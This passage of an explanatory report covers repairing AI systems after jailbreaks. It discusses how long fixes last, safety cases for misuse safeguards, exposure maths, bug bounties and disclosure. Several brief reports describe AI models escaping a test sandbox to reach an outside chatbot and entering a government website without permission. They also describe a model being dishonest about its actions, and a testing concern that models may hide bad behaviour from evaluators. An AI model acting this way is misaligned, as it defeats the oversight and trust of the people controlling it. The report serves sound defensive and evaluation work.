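A repair can also fail without an attacker, because ordinary traffic keeps producing the situations that caused trouble before. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, did too little to keep drivers paying attention. Tesla sent the cars a software update with more warnings and stricter checks. In April 2024 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into whether the update was adequate. It cited its own tests and crashes of cars that already had the update. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

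Two million cars will have some crashes whatever software they run, so crashes after a repair don't prove that the repair achieved nothing. To measure the effect, the regulator would need to compare crashes per mile with Autopilot on, before and after the update, on similar roads. The optional part of the update is a simpler problem. If the furniture shop's staff could switch off the new filter, and half of them did because it annoyed them, even a perfect filter would stop only half the false refunds.

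In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 cases of Waymo's driverless taxis illegally passing its school buses since the start of the school year. American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus is picking up or dropping off children with its red lights flashing. According to the district, at least five of the violations happened after Waymo had updated its software to prevent them. Waymo issued a recall in December, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation in January 2026.

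The Waymo school bus case is a better test of a repair than the Tesla crashes because buses run every school day and a car can break the law without hitting anyone, so failures show up within weeks instead of years. The children and bus drivers weren't trying to confuse the cars. Slightly different streets, lights and angles were apparently enough to produce cases that the update didn't cover. An attacker could look for those conditions on purpose, so the failure rate in normal traffic would understate how often an attacker could make a Waymo car drive past a school bus.

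### What made repairs last

Of these examples, Libratus and OpenBSD have the best records, and neither record is due to one especially good repair. Four conditions seem to matter, and learned systems can meet some of them more easily than others.

Having few possible inputs helps most, because a developer may then be able to deal with all of them. Researchers have almost perfectly solved a simpler form of two-player poker in which the players can't choose how much to bet. It has about $10^{13}$ decision points, compared with about $10^{161}$ in no-limit poker. OpenAI also made OpenAI Five's task easier by allowing only 17 of the game's 117 characters and removing several items. A chatbot that accepts free text has no such limit, but a developer can impose one. If the furniture shop replaced the chat about refunds with three menus of ten choices each, there would be 1,000 possible requests,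 and a tester could try every one in an afternoon.

A flaw with one identifiable cause is also much easier to repair for good. The iOS patch failed because it checked only one end of a range, and once somebody noticed, the remaining repair was obvious. KataGo's passing mistake was similar. But its trouble with rings of stones, like most jailbreaks, has no known single cause that anyone can remove. Stone recommends finding a flaw's root cause, looking for the same mistake elsewhere, and checking the patch against both. An engineer repairing a chatbot can do the last two steps, but finding the root cause is usually much harder because it lies somewhere in billions of weights.

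Speed is useful, but it can't make up for a narrow repair. The Dota 2 bot improved within two days and Libratus overnight, and in both cases the developers could repair the only copy that mattered. Tesla and Waymo can also update their cars quickly, by doing it remotely, but regulators were soon looking into further failures. Stone points out that releasing a patch quickly can conflict with making it comprehensive. One answer is to release a temporary patch first and a comprehensive one later, as OpenAI did when it used an old version of its bot for the opening while the new one kept practising. The danger is that once the temporary patch stops the complaints, nobody makes the permanent repair.

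The strongest protection is a proof that covers attacks nobody has tried. Brown and Sandholm could prove theirs because poker has fixed rules, every outcome is an amount of money, and one player's gain is the other's loss. Nobody can write down the payoffs of every conversation with a chatbot this way, but engineers can sometimes prove something about the ordinary program that carries out the chatbot's decisions. If a shop's payment program limits refunds to five a day, at no more than $400 each, and the chatbot has no other way to pay out money, the shop can't lose more than $2,000 a day to false refunds, even if the chatbot approves every false claim. The proof doesn't show whether the repair to the chatbot worked, and it holds only as long as nobody changes the payment program.

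## Deciding on return to use and watching afterwards

Whoever is responsible for a repaired system can return it to full use, return it with limited functions or users, or keep it withdrawn. Full use makes sense if attackers would have to spend more on the next exploit than they could gain from it, or if a failure would do little damage. Otherwise, limits may reduce the damage enough. If no limit can do that without making the system useless, it should stay withdrawn.

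### Writing the argument down

A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which takes its definition from the UK Ministry of Defence, distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. A developer can argue either that the model isn't capable of the dangerous task, or that it is capable but safeguards keep attackers from using it for that task. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 had elements of both, since the company argued that Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing new and trained a classifier to block it anyway.

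The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers build the argument in five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must stop.
2. Describe the safeguards, including those that keep the others effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, and have outsiders collect or check some of it.
4. Plan when to test them again.
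5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough.

Deciding whether to return a repaired system to use is difficult if nobody has set a pass mark beforehand, because the developer can then choose one that fits the results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer's framework only 50% for its evidence that its safeguards against a misbehaving model would suffice. The framework lists "potential" tests but doesn't specify what results would be good enough.

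Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through the argument for a hypothetical company whose chatbot could help amateurs cause large-scale harm. The company has to show that the chatbot, with its safeguards, doesn't increase the expected harm by more than a chosen threshold. That depends on several smaller claims:

| Claim | Support it needs |
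|---|---|
| The chatbot can add serious risk in only one way | Tests of what it can do without safeguards, and expert judgement |
| The test requests resemble what attackers would ask | Expert judgement |
| The safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in use | A comparison of the two versions |
| The red team is better at this than the likely attackers | Testers hired for their skill and paid for each success, with no shares in the company |
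| The model behaves in tests as it does in use | Evidence that it isn't hiding bad behaviour from testers |
| The company will correct a dangerous situation within a month | Written procedures |
| If the safeguards suddenly fail, the risk will take longer than a month to reach the threshold | Simulations |
| Nobody will remove the safeguards | Written commitments |

A repair can undermine several of these claims at once. For example, if the developer trains a filter on the red team's attacks, the filter may stop those testers but still let other attackers through. The company described by Clymer and colleagues therefore uses the red team's attacks only as it would use any reported jailbreak, through its regular updates.

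To turn the red team's results into an estimate of harm, they calculate

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts a year, $D$ is the damage from a successful one, $p(t)$ is the chance of success for somebody who spends time $t$, and $f(t)$ describes how long people are willing to spend. Safeguards reduce $R$ by making attackers slower. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 100 requests and, with no safeguards, can use five a day. That takes 20 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 60 days, the attacker needs 80 days to have the same chance of success, and people who would have spent 20 days but not 80 no longer get that far. The company then subtracts the harm that would have happened without the chatbot.

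It also simulates the release of a universal jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards. In Clymer and colleagues' illustration, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because attackers had a lot of work to do, so a company that reacted within one month would be in time. They admit that the model is a toy with very uncertain inputs, and they leave open what to do about harms that take only days. The furniture shop has that problem because a thief can collect a refund in minutes.

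The evidence that the company will act within a month is also weak, since it consists of the company's own written procedures. For a real developer, a record of how quickly it closed earlier exploits would be much better evidence.

### One chatbot, several decisions

Suppose the furniture shop has finished testing its repaired chatbot. The published message failed in all 50 attempts. None of 300 new variants of the staff story got money, so the success rate for such variants is probably below 1%. An expert who had read the filter's rules found a way around them after $2,400 of paid work, and the shop closed that gap. A second expert needed $3,000 to find another, which the shop also closed. The shop now assumes that the next exploit will cost a thief about $3,000.

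Whether that is enough depends on what the chatbot will do:

| Use | Most a thief could gain before staff noticed | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A garden centre has the same chatbot answer questions about opening hours | Nothing | Full return |
| The shop lets it pay refunds of up to $40, at most five a day | $200 | Return with these limits |
| The shop lets it pay refunds of up to $400, with no daily limit | $8,000 | Return, but staff approve each refund |
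| The shop lets it change delivery addresses on trade orders | $60,000 | This function stays withdrawn |

Nobody who wants money will spend $3,000 to get $200. Somebody might publish a new exploit that thieves could use for free, but they still couldn't take more than $200 a day. With the larger refunds, a thief could make a $5,000 profit.

On trade orders, a thief could use a single false address to get $60,000 worth of hotel furniture. If the chatbot saves $50 a day on this work, or about $18,000 a year, one theft every three years would wipe out the savings. The shop can't afford enough testing to show that thefts would be rarer than that. It could have an employee phone the customer before every change, but then the chatbot would save very little.

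The test results are the same in every row. To fully restore $400 refunds, the shop would need experts to spend well over $8,000 without finding anything. Alternatively, it could catch theft sooner. If staff caught a thief after two refunds, an exploit that cost $3,000 would earn the thief only $800.

All this assumes that attackers want to make a profit. A teenager with a free summer may do $3,000 worth of work just to embarrass the shop. For attackers like that, the shop should consider only the worst damage they could do.

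### How long the system is exposed

AISI found new universal jailbreaks in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6, so anyone who relies on a repaired chatbot should plan for the next exploit. Suppose that a new one appears an average of 30 days after each repair, and the developer takes 3 days to close it. In the long run, the system is exposed for

$$\frac{3}{30+3}\approx 9\%$$

of the time. If new exploits can also appear while the developer is still working on the last one, the figure is about 9.5%.

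Halving the repair time would reduce the 9% to 4.8%. Making exploits appear half as often would have the same effect, but that might require a better model, whereas faster repair might only require another engineer on call. Repair speed therefore matters a lot when further repairs are expected.

Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that updates its chatbot and filters every 24 hours to counter any new jailbreaks it has found. To test this process, they suggest that when a tester finds a jailbreak, the company make several variations of it, give each to a different tester, and measure how much the testers achieve before the updates stop them. This measures how well the company responds to exploits in general, which a test of a single repair can't do.

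However, the 9% figure assumes that the developer notices every exploit as soon as it appears. Suppose it notices three out of four immediately, but the fourth goes unnoticed for 60 days. The average exploit is then open for

$$0.75\times 3+0.25\times 63=18\text{ days}$$

and the system is exposed for 18 days out of every 48, or 37.5% of the time. The developer's records would still show that it closed every exploit within three days of learning about it.

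In this situation, reducing the repair time from three days to one would lower the exposure only to about 35%, while reducing the unnoticed period from 60 days to 20 would lower it to 21%. Sixty days may be too low an estimate, since attackers had used the software flaws that Bilge and Dumitraş studied for most of a year, on average, before anyone disclosed them. If nobody ever notices an exploit, the system stays exposed until some other change happens to block it.

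The shop can use these figures to check its decision on small refunds. If thieves take the full $200 on every exposed day, the shop loses an average of $18 a day at 9% exposure and $75 a day at 37.5%. If the chatbot saves $100 a day in wages, it is worth running in both cases, though the net gain in the second is only $25 a day.

### Keeping watch

A *bug bounty* pays outsiders to report weaknesses instead of using or selling them. On November 2, 2026, OpenAI announced much higher rewards for security flaws, up to nearly $172,000 for the most exceptional ones (Ticong, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, 2026). An ordinary critical flaw in ChatGPT earns up to $30,000 (Centrum.cz, *Hackeři získávají nebezpečnou výhodu. Podle OpenAI klasické zabezpečení nestačí*, 2026). OpenAI says a flaw that exposes other people's conversations, for example, would earn nearly the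 maximum. That is a conventional security flaw, and a programme that attracts people who find such flaws may not attract many who are good at jailbreaks.

The reward also has to compete with what a thief could make from the exploit. Somebody who could make $8,000 from false refunds won't report the exploit for $500 unless they are honest or afraid of getting caught. Clymer and colleagues propose that the company buy jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what an amateur might pay. Watching those prices would also give the company an independent estimate of how hard its safeguards are to beat, though buying jailbreaks gives people a reason to produce more of them.

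Some people will report a weakness without payment if they know where to send it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But even FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, reports that developers dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetables for updates and don't guarantee action. A business choosing a chatbot could ask for a contract that sets a deadline for fixing reported weaknesses.

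Bounty programmes also get a lot of useless reports, and AI has made this worse. HackerOne's reports rose 22% in one quarter of 2026, according to *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026). HackerOne now checks reporters' identities and has AI agents close obvious spam and duplicates. HackenProof, a bounty platform for cryptocurrency companies, has AI sort 70% of its reports with no human involved. Filtering with AI gets genuine reports to an engineer sooner, but if the AI mistakes a genuine report for spam, the weakness stays unfixed.

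A developer can also keep attacking its own system. OpenAI says it will run automated attacks on GPT-5.6 for as long as people use the model. This is an easy way to notice when an update has reopened an old weakness, but it is less reliable for finding new ones, as OpenAI's earlier search showed.

A developer that monitors accounts can find exploits that nobody reports. OpenAI can ban a suspicious account, apply stricter filters to it, or cut off its access to sensitive functions. A business that builds on OpenAI's models can include an identifier for each user in its requests, so that OpenAI can act against one user instead of the whole business. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring how much bans slow attackers down by having a separate team try to get new accounts after a ban, then counting the time this takes as part of the effort an attack requires.

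If monitoring shows that someone is using an exploit, the quickest response is usually to switch off the function it abuses. This ends the exposure within minutes, but legitimate customers lose the function until the repair is ready. Clymer and colleagues advise developers to practise their response before release. The shop could tell its staff on a quiet day that refunds must stop, and time how long it takes. It might find that only one employee has the password and that he is away.

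### Reopening the decision

The decision to return a system to use is based on evidence about one version, its functions and the attacks known at the time, so a change in any of these can make the decision out of date. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists events that call for new tests, including new ways to get around safeguards, new software that lets models act as agents, and a developer's decision to let customers fine-tune a model.

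A new exploit from the same family is the most direct evidence against a repair. If someone gets a refund from the shop by claiming to be a retired employee, the filter doesn't stop variants as well as the tests suggested, and the shop should consider a broader repair or a stricter limit. An unrelated exploit, such as a forged receipt, is not evidence against that filter. But if someone found it for $200, the shop was wrong to assume that the next exploit would cost $3,000 to find, and it should review every decision based on that figure.

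A model update requires the replay test, new variants and at least a short adaptive attack. The shop may not know that its supplier has updated the model, so it should ask for advance notice and run a saved set of test messages every night.

A new function can make an exploit more damaging even if the chatbot itself stays the same. Suppose the shop lets the chatbot issue store credit as well as refunds, and forgets to limit the credit. An exploit that was worth $200 might now be worth thousands. The people who approved the chatbot should therefore write down what they approved it for, which changes would cancel the approval, and who can switch it off without waiting for a meeting.

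### Promises made in 2026

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised to publish more about its severity scale soon, and it released a draft in July. It also promised to monitor the main channels for reporting jailbreaks around the clock, notify the government when it found a significant jailbreak, and share any new safeguards for independent testing. CAISI had already tested the July classifier, which shows that Anthropic can share safeguards in this way. The best evidence that Anthropic is keeping its other promises would be a list of reported jailbreaks, with the dates on which it received each report, installed a repair and received independent test results.

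OpenAI promised in July to keep testing GPT-5.6 after release and described a rapid-response team. In August it added results from GPT-Red, its automated attacker, to its published account of the model, so at least some testing continued. The account doesn't include how long the response team takes to close a jailbreak, which an outsider would need to know to calculate exposure.

In September, one of OpenAI's models exploited a flaw in network settings to reach an outside chatbot during a test. OpenAI then suspended training of its most powerful models and said it would resume only once it was confident that it had fixed the problem, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). It resumed this training on October 1 with extra safeguards and no internet access. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI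 safety, announced several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise. The new vulnerabilities may have been unrelated to the original flaw, and Singh's short report doesn't describe how serious they were. But outsiders can hardly check a promise that depends on "once we are confident", since only OpenAI knows how confident it was. If it had promised to wait until METR and Redwood had tested the new safeguards and found no way out, everyone could have seen whether it kept that promise.

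OpenAI has shown that it will sometimes hold a model back. It cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and sometimes acted without users' permission. OpenAI's record on telling people about failures is worse. One of the company's models got into an Australian government website in June, but The Korea Times reports that Australia heard about it only in September, through an email to a public mailbox. OpenAI apologised for its handling of this. Customers would also want to hear about a vulnerability in their chatbot in less than three months.

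### How much to publish about a repair

Outsiders need to know what a repair is supposed to do before they can check it. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a detailed list of the hacking tasks that its classifiers are and aren't meant to block. With that list, a tester can tell whether an answer got past the safeguards or was always allowed, which should prevent some arguments over what counts as a jailbreak.

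Anthropic was less open about another of Fable 5's safeguards, which restricted help with developing advanced language models. Users couldn't see when it was operating. Fortune reports that Anthropic later made it visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Hidden safeguards are a particular problem for evaluators, who may think a model can't do something when a safeguard is stopping it.

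Publishing details of a system's safeguards is dangerous because attackers can read them too. OpenAI released only a summary of its internal report on GPT-5.6's safeguards, partly because the full version contained information that attackers could use. But attackers can also probe the safeguards by sending messages, so secrecy will probably only delay them.

Most of what a customer needs to know is of little use to an attacker. A developer can publish which version it repaired, what kind of failure the repair should prevent, who attacked it, what access they had, how long they spent and how often they succeeded. It can withhold the working exploit, the exact threshold of each classifier and any test messages it wants to use again. Independent testers should see everything and be free to publish their conclusions. AISI similarly recommends that outside experts review the developer's full argument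 and that the public get a version with the sensitive parts removed.

When to publish the details of a weakness depends on who has to install the repair. A company that runs its own chatbot can publish them as soon as it has installed the repair. If people have downloaded the model, any details the developer publishes will help attackers target those who haven't updated. The developer should first warn these users and give them time to update. But it can't wait for all of them, because attackers may already know about the weakness, and users who haven't heard of it can't protect themselves.
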